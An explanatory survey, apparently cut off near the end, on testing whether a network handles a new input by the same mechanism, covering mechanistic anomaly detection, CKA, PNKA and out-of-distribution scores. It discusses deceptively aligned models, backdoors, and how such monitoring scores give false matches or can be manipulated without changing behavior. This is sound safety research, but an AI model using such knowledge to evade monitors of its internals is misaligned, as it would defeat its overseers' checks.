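# Similarity of internal computation as a test of whether a neural network handles a new input by the same mechanism

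## How a test result could carry over to a new input

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs on the training examples are good enough. Nobody writes down the method that the network ends up using, and developers find out what it does mainly by running it on test inputs. In use, it also meets inputs that nobody tested. One proposal for extending the test results to a new input is to compare the network's internal computation on that input with its computation on tested inputs. If they are similar, the network is presumably handling both by the same mechanism, meaning the internal process that leads from an input to an output, and the test results should hold for the new input too.

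Testers cannot try every possible input to a language model. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. Testers therefore sample, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a paper on estimating what a program does from arguments about its structure, describes what sampling misses. To estimate the frequency of a behavior that has probability p, a tester may need on the order of 1/p samples. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, a tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random has a 90 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior. Results on one source of inputs may also not hold on another. Some properties are hard to measure even on the inputs tested. For example, a tester can score truthfulness only as far as the tester can tell true answers from false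 ones.

Good test results also don't show how the model produced them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models may behave identically while one computes soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. A model may also be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well under training while pursuing other aims. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), standard behavioral safety measures such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs) are not robust against this. For this reason, some safety arguments appeal to the model's internals.

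### A network small enough to read

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces any negative result by zero. The vector of numbers that a layer produces on a given input is its activation. (In a language model a layer produces one such vector for every token.)

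A network can find the larger of two positive whole numbers, a and b, using a middle layer of two units. The first unit computes a − b, the second copies b, and each outputs zero in place of a negative result. The last layer adds their outputs. On the input (7, 3), the middle activation is (4, 3) and the output is 7. On (2, 5), the activation is (0, 5) and the output is 5.

Attribution estimates how much an internal part contributed to a given output. On (7, 3) the first unit contributed 4 and the second 3, while on (2, 5) the first contributed nothing. These figures are exact because the output is a sum. In a large network, the later layers combine their inputs nonlinearly, so attribution methods can only approximate each part's contribution.

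Ablation tests a part by removing or replacing its output. Setting the first unit to zero lowers the answer on (7, 3) to 3 and leaves the answer on (2, 5) at 5. The result depends on the replacement value. If an experimenter instead uses the unit's average over the two inputs, which is 2, the answers become 5 and 7, so the ablation now makes the answer on (2, 5) wrong, even though the unit's original output there was 0.

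Activations show which numbers are present, whereas attribution and ablation concern what effect those numbers had. Researchers have long trained small classifiers, called probes, to read properties such as sentence length from a layer's activations, but Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in them.

### Is this for the normal reason?

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, gave the best-known version of this problem in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In his example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. On every example in a carefully checked dataset, the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it does stay there.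 On a new input, the model again predicts that the cameras will show the diamond. It may do so because the diamond is safe, or because a robber will swap in a fake between two frames of video or tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in each case, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Christiano proposed finding the explanation for the regularity on the checked data and asking whether that explanation still applies to the new input. He called this task mechanistic anomaly detection.

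Christiano distinguished mechanistic anomaly detection from ordinary anomaly detection, which Frank (2024), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning. II. Anomaly detection*, describes as identifying observations that deviate from typical patterns. Christiano was looking for outliers in how the model handles an input. He noted that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on a strange one. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* describes a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which the model scores well, but for a different reason than the one behind its good average score.

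Many of the cases he had in mind are more ordinary than a robbery. For example, a language model writes that one event took place at 12:03 and another at 12:04. It may represent them as a minute apart, or the second as scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the first.

A simple example is a program in Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) that takes three positive whole numbers (a, b, c) and accepts them if max(a, b) = max(b, c). The program can accept for two reasons. The first is that b is at least as large as a and c, so both maxima equal b. Neyman puts the chance of this at roughly one third. The second is that a = c, which happens very rarely.

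Adding one unit to the small network above lets it implement this program. The new unit computes c − b and outputs zero if the result is negative. The two maxima are equal exactly when the first and third units output the same value.

| Input (a, b, c) | Middle activation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 9, 5) | (0, 9, 0) | accept | b is largest |
| (3, 900, 5) | (0, 900, 0) | accept | b is largest |
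| (9, 8, 9) | (1, 8, 1) | accept | a = c |
| (8, 2, 5) | (6, 2, 3) | reject | neither |

Ablation distinguishes the two kinds of acceptance. With the first unit set to zero, the program still accepts (3, 9, 5) but rejects (9, 8, 9), which now gives 8 on one side and 9 on the other.

Testers could easily miss the rare reason. Suppose they draw a, b and c uniformly at random from the integers 1 to 1,000. The program then accepts about 33.4 percent of triples because b is largest, and about one in 2,000 only because a = c. The rare reason accounts for about one in 670 accepted triples, so a random set of 100 accepted triples has an 86 percent chance of containing no such case.

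Christiano also sketched how a detector could decide what to flag when a behavior has several causes. Each reason accounts for some share of the behavior on the checked data, and the tester picks a small number ε that exceeds the total share of the bad reasons. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the behavior is then a candidate for the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new input if any candidate set fails to explain the behavior on it. In the max program, with ε at 1 percent, "b is largest" is a candidate set on its own because it covers 99.85 percent of acceptances. It does not explain (9, 8, 9), so the detector flags that triple. With ε at 0.1 percent, every candidate set must include a = c, which explains the triple, so the detector does not flag it.

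For a real network, nobody can yet write down the list of reasons. Christiano acknowledged in 2022 that he had no adequate notion of an explanation, and the 2024 paper still describes finding a suitable way to combine such arguments as an open problem. Researchers have meanwhile built substitute measures that compare some trace of the computation on a new input with the same trace on tested inputs.

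### What a usable measure has to do

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a setting in which a defender has a trained model and a trusted set, which is a collection of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, but does not know how the model was trained. The defender must decide whether the model is handling a single new input normally. A measure that serves this purpose must therefore take one new input and a trusted set and return a score. This rules out measures that only compare two whole datasets, as well as classifiers that need labeled examples of the bad mechanism, since the defender may have none.

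The score also needs a threshold. A tester with no anomalous examples to tune it on can hold back part of the trusted set and choose a threshold that 99 percent of the held-back inputs pass. This sets the false alarm rate at about 1 percent for inputs like the trusted ones, but it does not determine the error rates on other kinds of input.

A false match occurs when two inputs are judged similar although the model handles them by different mechanisms, and a false mismatch occurs when they are judged different although the mechanism is the same. Plain distance between activations produces both errors in the max program. Suppose the trusted set contains only the triple (3, 9, 5). The activation for (9, 8, 9), which uses the rare mechanism, is about 1.7 away from the trusted activation, while the activation for (3, 900, 5), which uses the ordinary mechanism, is 891 away. A threshold of 10 accepts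 the first triple and flags the second, and no other threshold classifies both correctly.

A false match is the more dangerous error because it leads a tester to rely on results that do not apply. Lee and colleagues show how one can arise even when the measure covers a part of the network that affects the output. They imagine training data for English-to-Spanish translation in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and a neuron whose activation determines whether the model writes the masculine *el*. Equal activation of the neuron might mean that the model has detected a doctor or that it has detected a man, and the training data cannot show which because the two always occur together.

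False mismatches are also a problem. ARC admits that if the checked data contain no robbery attempts, a detector may treat a clever defense of the diamond as just as suspicious as tampering with the cameras. In a comment on the forum copy, which Christiano posted as paulfchristiano (2022), Vaniver objected that this is not a side issue, because the typical important case is "wanting to do things for unusual reasons". Part of Christiano's answer, in the post itself, is that some uses can tolerate false mismatches. When the worry is deception, he suggests, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar case and have people look at it. How practical that is depends on how many cases are flagged.

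Most studies summarize a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold loosens. The area under it equals the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three anomalous inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal inputs score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The 0.9 is higher than all four normal scores, and the 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher than three. The anomalous input therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

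A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when anomalies are rare, because most of the inputs it flags may be normal. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90 percent of anomalies and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal inputs. Among a million inputs, it would catch 90 of the 100 anomalies and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged inputs would be anomalous.

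The choice of normal inputs for the comparison matters as much. If the anomalies come from an unfamiliar source and the normal inputs from the trusted one, a score that responds only to unfamiliar inputs will seem to detect anomalies well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) guards against this by fitting its detector on easy trusted questions and comparing anomalous hard questions with normal hard ones.

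### Unusual input, different mechanism, different behavior

A measure of internal similarity can support three separate claims about a new input: that it looks unusual, that the model handles it by a different mechanism, and that the model behaves differently on it, so the test results don't carry over. Much of the confusion in the subject comes from treating these as one claim.

In the max program, unusual inputs and new mechanisms don't always occur together. The program handles (3, 900, 5) in the ordinary way, although that input is unusual compared with the trusted triple, and it uses a new mechanism for (9, 8, 9), which looks ordinary. It gives the correct answer on both, so a new mechanism doesn't necessarily cause a failure.

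Conversely, a network can process a new input the same way as its test inputs and still get it wrong. If the two-number network is tested only on positive numbers and then given (−5, −3), both units output zero, and it answers 0 instead of −3. It has applied the same weights and the same rule as before, and arguably the same mechanism, outside the range where that mechanism works. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case from practice. Models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another turned out to predict the answer from only one of the two sentences, because the popular datasets allowed it. Such a model can answer correctly on the test set and then get a new input wrong using the same shortcut, even if its internal computation matches perfectly.

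Each claim needs different evidence. Showing that a score separates inputs from two sources supports only the first. For the second, an experimenter needs cases where the mechanism is known independently. ARC recommends backdoors, which are hidden triggers deliberately trained into a model, because the second mechanism certainly exists there. An experimenter can also use programs with known structure, or ablations that separate the mechanisms directly. The third claim matters most to a tester. Testing it requires computing the score on inputs outside the tests, then checking whether the model's behavior on the matching inputs agrees with the test results, and whether it agrees less often on the rest.

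## Centered kernel alignment, a similarity score for whole datasets

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a representational similarity index, a score for comparing two layers or two models on the same list of inputs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) count it among the most widely used metrics for comparing internal computation in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey of how far large models come to represent data alike. CKA helps answer questions such as whether two networks trained from different random weights ended up with similar layers, or which layer of a small network corresponds to a given layer of a large one. These questions compare networks on fixed inputs, whereas testing whether a model handles an unfamiliar input by the same mechanism requires comparing inputs within a fixed network.

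### From activations to one number

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) brought centered kernel alignment (CKA) into the study of neural networks. Two networks are hard to compare unit by unit because the fifth unit of one has no particular relation to the fifth unit of the other, and their layers may differ in width. CKA instead measures how similarly each network represents each pair of inputs, then compares the two resulting patterns of similarity.

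Suppose n inputs go through both networks. Their activations in the first network form a table X with one row per input and one column per unit, and their activations in the second form a table Y. Row i must correspond to the same input in both tables. Computing linear CKA then takes four steps.

1. Subtract from each column its mean. This is the centering.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ, an n-by-n table. Its entry (i, j) is the dot product of rows i and j, which is large when the first network represents inputs i and j alike. Compute L = YYᵀ in the same way for the second network.
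3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large when both networks treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. It equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), which is the same as ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other.
4. Divide by the sizes of K and L, where the size ‖M‖ of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

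The result is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

which runs from 0 to 1. For example, let two networks with one unit each give the activations 1, 2, 6 and 1, 3, 5 on three inputs. After centering these are −2, −1, 3 and −2, 0, 2. The product YᵀX is 4 + 0 + 6 = 10, so the numerator is 100. The sizes are 14 and 8, and CKA is 100/112, or about 0.89. With one unit on each side, CKA is just the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient.

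The dot product in step 2 can be replaced by another similarity function, called a kernel. The usual alternative is the RBF kernel, which gives more weight to small distances between activations. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF kernel and the dot product gave similar results in most of their experiments, and later work has mostly used the linear (dot-product) version.

### Which changes leave the score unchanged

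CKA doesn't change if you rotate or reflect a network's activations, reorder its units, or multiply all the activations by the same number. This is sensible, because none of these changes affects which inputs lie close together relative to the rest.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older index, finds a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It repeats this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The result stays the same under every invertible linear transformation of the activations. A good argument for this invariance is that the next layer could undo any such transformation with its own weights, leaving the network's output unchanged. Two variants are SVCCA, which runs CCA after dropping the directions in which activations vary least, and PWCCA (projection-weighted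 CCA), which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, an index with full invariance gives the same result whatever the activations are, as long as no input's activation is a linear combination of the others. As a sanity check, they also trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts and found, for each layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another copy. This was the corresponding layer 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA, and between 1.4 and 15.1 percent of the time with the CCA family. On Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, all the indices did reasonably well.

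A drawback of CKA's stricter standard is that the score depends on the scale of individual units. Suppose a layer has two units whose activations on four inputs are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). If a second network multiplies the second unit by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, both networks compute the same function, but the CKA between the two layers is 0.71.

Neuroscientists use a method closely related to CKA, called representational similarity analysis (RSA). They record the responses of two systems, such as a brain area and a network layer, to the same stimuli. For each system, they tabulate how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ, then compare the two tables. RSA follows the same logic as CKA, but it often measures similarity by correlation or cosine instead of the dot product. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) note in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel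 Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that this makes RSA sensitive to rotations of the data.

### One input among a thousand

CKA can't score a new input against a trusted set, for three separate reasons.

CKA needs paired rows, meaning that row i of X and row i of Y must come from the same input. A new input and a trusted one are different inputs. CKA can still be computed on two different datasets of equal size, but the result then depends on the arbitrary order of the rows. In the three-input example, reordering the second list from 1, 3, 5 to 1, 5, 3 drops CKA from 0.89 to 0.04. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024), a study of models that estimate a person's pulse from video, defines a score of this kind. It computes CKA between a model's activations on its own training dataset and on a different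 one, then averages over layers. The hope was that a higher score would go with a smaller error on the new dataset, but the study cautions that the mismatch between the data may dilute the signal with incidental features.

CKA also averages over the dataset. Suppose one network has an activation of +1 on 500 inputs and −1 on another 500, and a second network has the same activations except on one input, where the sign is flipped. If the next layer turns the sign into a yes-or-no answer, the two networks give opposite answers on that input. The dot product of the two lists of activations is 999 − 1 = 998, so CKA is about 998²/1,000², or 0.996. Flipping 20 inputs, ten from each group, still leaves it at 0.92. A high CKA score therefore doesn't show that the networks match on any particular input.

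The last reason is the centering. With a single row, the column mean is the row itself, so subtracting it leaves zeros and CKA is 0/0. Adding one trusted input doesn't help, because after centering the two rows are always exact opposites. Any two representations of the same two inputs then get a CKA of exactly 1, provided each network represents the two inputs differently.

### Scores that move for the wrong reasons

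Even on its own ground, two networks and a long list of shared inputs, CKA can mislead. Trusted sets tend to be small and layers wide, which makes the number of inputs the most relevant problem. Murphy and colleagues cite an approximation for the CKA of two tables of unrelated random numbers, with N inputs and P₁ and P₂ units:

CKA ≈ √(P₁ / (P₁ + N + 1)) · √(P₂ / (P₂ + N + 1)).

For two unrelated tables from layers of 4,096 units, the ordinary score comes to 0.98 with 100 prompts and 0.04 with 100,000. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units with others of 10 to 250,000 units, and the ordinary score rose with the number of units across that range.

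The same test was then repeated with real data, comparing two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings, so that each picture was matched to the brain response to some other picture, hardly lowered ordinary CKA, and didn't lower it at all for magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA, which uses an unbiased estimate of the quantity in step 3, gave zero for random and shuffled data. With the data in the right order, it gave a small positive value for brain scans and zero for magnetic recordings. It therefore makes sense to use debiased CKA and run a shuffled control. The correction doesn't remove the need for data, though. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that ordinary CKA needs 10,000 images to stabilize in its linear version and 30,000 with a narrow RBF kernel.

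Irrelevant activity can also lower the score between networks that use the same mechanism. Suppose one network has a single unit that carries the answer as +1 or −1, and another has the same unit plus 99 others that are also ±1 but uncorrelated with the answer and with each other. If the later layers ignore those 99 units, the networks compute the answer identically, yet the CKA between them is 1/√100, or 0.1. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step and carry a state forward) to solve a task in a new way, so they penalized similarity to a network that had already solved it. They point out that if the penalty were CKA or RSA, a network could keep the old solution and add enough activity unrelated to the task to bring either score as close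 to 0 as one likes. They instead penalized how well the new network's activity linearly predicts the old one's. This did produce different mechanisms. On a task of adding up a noisy signal, ordinary networks held the running total by resting at points along a line, while the penalized ones used oscillations.

Networks that come from ordinary training can also have low similarity without using different mechanisms. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many recurrent networks trained on the same tasks and found that both CKA and SVCCA grouped them by architecture. But Qian and Pehlevan cite the same work for the finding that such networks often implement the same solution, based on the arrangement of their resting points.

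Finally, a few extreme points can swamp everything else. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when an experimenter copies a set of activations and moves some of them a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖mean of S‖² / average of ‖x‖²) · √d,

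where S is the smaller group (whether the moved points or the ones left in place), ρ is its share of the total, and d estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively fill. If the smaller group is a single input out of n, the first factor is about 1/n and CKA falls almost to nothing.

Suppose one of the thousand inputs from the earlier example moves from +1 to +501 instead of having its sign flipped. A next layer that uses only the sign still gives the same answer on every input, but CKA falls to 0.009. The flip, which did change an answer, lowered CKA by only 0.004. Davari and colleagues prove that, for classifiers in general, shifting a whole class away from the boundary can lower CKA even when the boundary and margin stay the same. They also describe an optimization procedure that raises or lowers CKA between networks without substantially changing what the networks do. The problem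 also occurs without deliberate manipulation. They cite earlier work that traced a well-known pattern of high CKA among the late layers of large networks to a few dominant data points.

### Whether the indices track behavior

If CKA can change while behavior stays the same, how often do the two change together in practice? *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) describes the first systematic test. It compares CKA and PWCCA with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an old and simple measure that rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures the remaining difference.

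One experiment deleted information from the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, starting with the directions in which activations varied least, and tracked how well a probe could still read the sentiment of a sentence from what remained. A change counted as detectable when a similarity index rated it larger than the difference between two networks trained from different random starts. CKA detected the change only after 97 percent of the directions were gone, by which point the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80 to 63 percent, with 50 percent being chance. Procrustes detected it after about 85 percent were gone, and PWCCA after about 55 percent. CKA squares the spread of the activations in each direction, so the few directions with the largest spread determine the result.

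Their main test was more general. From a collection of networks, they chose the one that scored best on some behavior as the reference, and measured how far every other network was from it, both in the index and in the behavior. They used the rank correlation between the two distances to measure how well the index tracks the behavior. This correlation is 1 if the distances put the networks in the same order and near 0 if they are unrelated.

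| What varied between networks | Behavior | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer depth | Probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and deleted directions | Probe on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed of the final training stage | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds of both training stages | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
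| Random seeds of both training stages | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Random start, image classifiers | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

The encouraging result is in the third row, which covers 100 copies of BERT that did about equally well on ordinary test sentences but scored anywhere from 0 to nearly 60 percent on pairs designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words. Ding and colleagues computed the indices on ordinary sentences only, so similarity on familiar data carried information about behavior on unfamiliar data. In the last three rows it carried almost none. One possible reason they give is that accuracy varied less there, which leaves less to predict. A correlation of 0.46 also concerns only which models will differ in overall accuracy, not which inputs a given model will get wrong.

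*ReSi (2024)*, a later and broader benchmark, tests similarity indices against two kinds of ground truth. The first test checks whether an index rates two networks as further apart when their output probabilities are further apart. The second checks whether it can recover groups of networks that were built to be alike within a group and different across groups. Like the tests by Ding and colleagues, both compare networks over a shared dataset, so a good result on either would not show that an index works for single inputs.

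In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of index matters less than the disagreements above suggest. They prove that if the activations of two networks match up to a linear map (plus a constant) in two adjacent layers, and the task forces the networks to use all their units, then the individual units match as well. A second group of theorems assumes a match only at the last layer and shows that the earlier layers match too. The result requires the networks to be minimal, which excludes a network with 99 idle units like the one above, and it's an open question how close large trained networks come to meeting the conditions. The theorems also establish the match only over the fixed set of inputs that defines the task.

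### A score for each input

*Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) addresses the averaging problem with a measure called pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA). PNKA uses the same tables K and L as CKA but compares them one row at a time. Row i of K lists how similar input i is to every other input in the first network, and row i of L does the same for the second. The score of input i is the cosine between the two rows, so it is high when the input has the same neighbors in both networks.

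On the thousand inputs with one flipped sign, this per-input score identifies the flipped input, which CKA couldn't do. That input scores −0.998 and the other 999 score +0.998. The average over all thousand is 0.996, the same as CKA.

The main experiment used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, to compare pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. CKA between such pairs was above 0.9, but on average 710 of the images had PNKA scores below 0.85. The two classifiers disagreed on most of these images, and most were misclassified. When Kolling and colleagues altered a tenth of the test images, for instance with adversarial changes, the altered images also scored lower than the rest.

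Unlike CKA, this score applies to individual inputs and has a demonstrated link to behavior. Its predictions are narrow, though, because a tester can find out whether two classifiers disagree on an image by running both and comparing their answers, without using their activations. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so part of the score's link to misclassification follows from its link to disagreement. An input that both networks handle by the same bad shortcut would also score high.

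Kolling and colleagues also used PNKA within a single network. They compared a layer with the same layer minus one neuron, which gives a kind of ablation result for every input. The images whose scores dropped most when a given neuron was missing came mostly from one or two classes. To check this link between neurons and classes, they picked the 50 neurons most tied to each class and trained a simple classifier on those alone. The classifier for cats was right 98 percent of the time, against 82 percent with 50 random neurons. PNKA can also show which inputs a change to a model affected most. The researchers applied it to word vectors before and after two attempts to remove gender stereotypes, and the words that moved most were ones like *waiter* and *waitress*, whose gender is part of their meaning, rather than stereotyped ones like *doctor* and *nurse*.

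Testing one new input against a trusted set with PNKA, though, still requires a second representation, from another network or an altered copy of the same one. Like CKA, PNKA is also sensitive to outliers. Every row of the tables includes every other input, so moving one of the thousand inputs from +1 to +501 lowers all thousand scores to about 0.09, including those of the 999 inputs that didn't move.

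## Out-of-distribution scores and whether they predict a classifier's errors

PNKA can be applied to a single input, but only by comparing two networks. Out-of-distribution detection scores need only one. Each score is computed from a new input and a reference set, usually the training data, and is meant to show whether the input came from a different source. Nearly all of this work concerns image classifiers. The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence in its answer, and it is the baseline for more elaborate scores.

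### Mahalanobis distance

Plain distance between activations counts a difference of 1 the same in every unit, although one unit may vary by hundreds over the trusted set and another hardly at all. Mahalanobis distance measures each difference against the usual spread in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made it into a score for neural networks. Let φ(x) be the activation of input x in some layer and μ_c the average activation of the training inputs of class c. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how far activations spread around their class averages in each direction, pooled over all classes. The score is

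M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. Suppose there is one class with its average at (0, 0), a variance of 1 along the first axis and a variance of 0.01 along the second. The point (0, 0.5) lies at Mahalanobis distance √(0.25/0.01) = 5, and the point (2, 0) lies at distance 2, though the first is four times nearer in plain distance.

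In the max program, this fixes the error that plain distance made. Suppose the trusted set consists of many triples that the program accepts because b is largest, with a, b and c drawn from 1 to 1,000. Their middle activations all have the form (0, b, 0), where b averages about 750 with a standard deviation of about 194. The other two units never vary, so Σ has no inverse unless a small constant, say 0.01, is added to each variance. With that constant, the ordinary triple (3, 900, 5) lies 0.8 from the average. The triple (9, 8, 9), which the program accepts for the rare reason, lies about 15 away, mostly because two units that output 0 for every trusted triple each output 1.

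This depends on what else is in the reference set. A real classifier's reference set covers all its classes, so here it would also include rejected triples. The first unit often has large values on those, which raises its pooled standard deviation to about 200, so an output of 1 no longer stands out. The triple (9, 8, 9) then scores almost the same as the trusted triple (3, 9, 5).

One of two common variants of the score is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021. It subtracts a second squared distance, computed from the mean and covariance of all the training activations regardless of class. In the two-axis example, suppose there are many other classes whose averages differ widely along the first axis but not along the second, and the overall mean is also (0, 0). The overall variances might then be 100 and 0.01. The point (0, 0.5) now scores 25 − 25 =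 0 and the point (2, 0) scores 4 − 0.04 = 3.96, so their order reverses. The relative score discounts deviations in directions that don't separate the classes. That helps if such deviations are noise, but a new mechanism could also cause them.

The other variant divides every activation by its length before computing anything. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) explain why this helps. They compared two strong image classifiers on NINCO, a set of pictures that people had checked to make sure they show none of the classifiers' known objects. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images, the Mahalanobis score accepted 58.2 percent of the NINCO pictures on one classifier and 31.3 percent on the other, although the first classifier was more accurate. In the first, the lengths of the activations varied far more than the score's Gaussian assumption allows, and any input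 with a short activation was scored as familiar, whatever its source. This also explains why the score often accepts an all-black picture, which tends to produce small activations. Normalizing improved detection significantly and consistently across 44 models. *MahaVar* (2026) extends the normalized score by also using how much an input's distances to the different classes vary.

### Nearest neighbors and energy

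Nearest-neighbor scores drop the Gaussian assumption and use the trusted activations themselves. With z(x) = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ for the normalized activation, the score is

D_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍k₎‖,

where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest trusted activation. Sun and colleagues introduced this version in 2022. The choice of k determines how much weight a stray trusted input has. Suppose, leaving out the normalization, that four trusted activations lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and a new one lies at 9. The distance to its nearest neighbor is 1, but the distance to its second-nearest is 7.

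The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, uses only the logits f_c(x):

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)).

An input with a very negative energy counts as familiar. Logits of (10, 0, 0) give an energy of about −10.0, and logits of (4, 3, 3) give −4.55. Softmax confidence ranks the two inputs the same way, at 0.9999 for the first and 0.58 for the second. Adding 10 to each of the second input's logits gives (14, 13, 13). Its confidence stays at 0.58, but its energy falls to −14.55, which makes it look more familiar than the first input.

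The two distances depend on the activation in one layer, now usually the last one before the logits. Two inputs with the same activation there get the same score, however differently the earlier layers processed them. Energy depends only on the logits, so two inputs with the same logits get the same energy. A score based only on the logits would not help in Christiano's vault example, but an activation distance might, if it uses a layer where the activations for the safe diamond and the swapped one still differ.

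### A perfect detector still misses errors

The usual test for these scores is whether they separate two datasets. In 2018 Lee and colleagues took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and mixed its test images with photographs of house numbers. At a threshold that kept 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, the classifier's confidence alone rejected 32 percent of the house numbers, and Mahalanobis distance on the last hidden layer rejected 55 percent. Combining the distances from all the layers and slightly altering each input beforehand raised this to 96 percent. In this test, though, the classifier gets every unusual input wrong, because it has no class for house numbers.

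Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how many of a classifier's errors would remain with a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs. They simulated one from the known labels and ran it on 54 combinations of a network and a test mixture. Each mixture combined ordinary test images with images of new classes, with blurred, pixelated or brightened images, or with adversarial ones. The perfect detector missed some errors because the classifier also errs on ordinary images. It typically missed more than 7 percent of the errors when the out-of-distribution images came from new classes, and a larger share with the other kinds. It also rejected images that the classifier got right. One network correctly classified 93.7 percent of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 80.4 percent of moderately brightened ones, all of which a detector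 of changed inputs would reject.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, energy and plain confidence, and found that the detectors ranked differently at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than at detecting errors. They also suggested leaving the training inputs that the model gets wrong out of the reference set, which removed only 127 of 50,000 images for one of their networks. With this change, a detector that draws boxes around the training activations and flags whatever falls outside caught 77 percent of errors instead of 75, with almost no loss of precision.

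Other researchers have adopted this standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a detector as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever distribution the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same standard to a vision system that helps aircraft land. But the older standard persists, partly because researchers never agreed on the field's goal. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the task as finding inputs from a different distribution, then mentions another definition, finding inputs to which the model can't or shouldn't generalize.

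### How plain confidence compares

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) contains the broadest of the early comparisons. It evaluates each score against the classifier's own mistakes, using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The score ranks the inputs from most to least trusted, and AURC is the average of the error rates among the top one, the top two, and so on through the full set, so lower is better. With four inputs and one error, a score that ranks the error last gets (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/4)/4 = 0.06, and one that ranks it first gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52.

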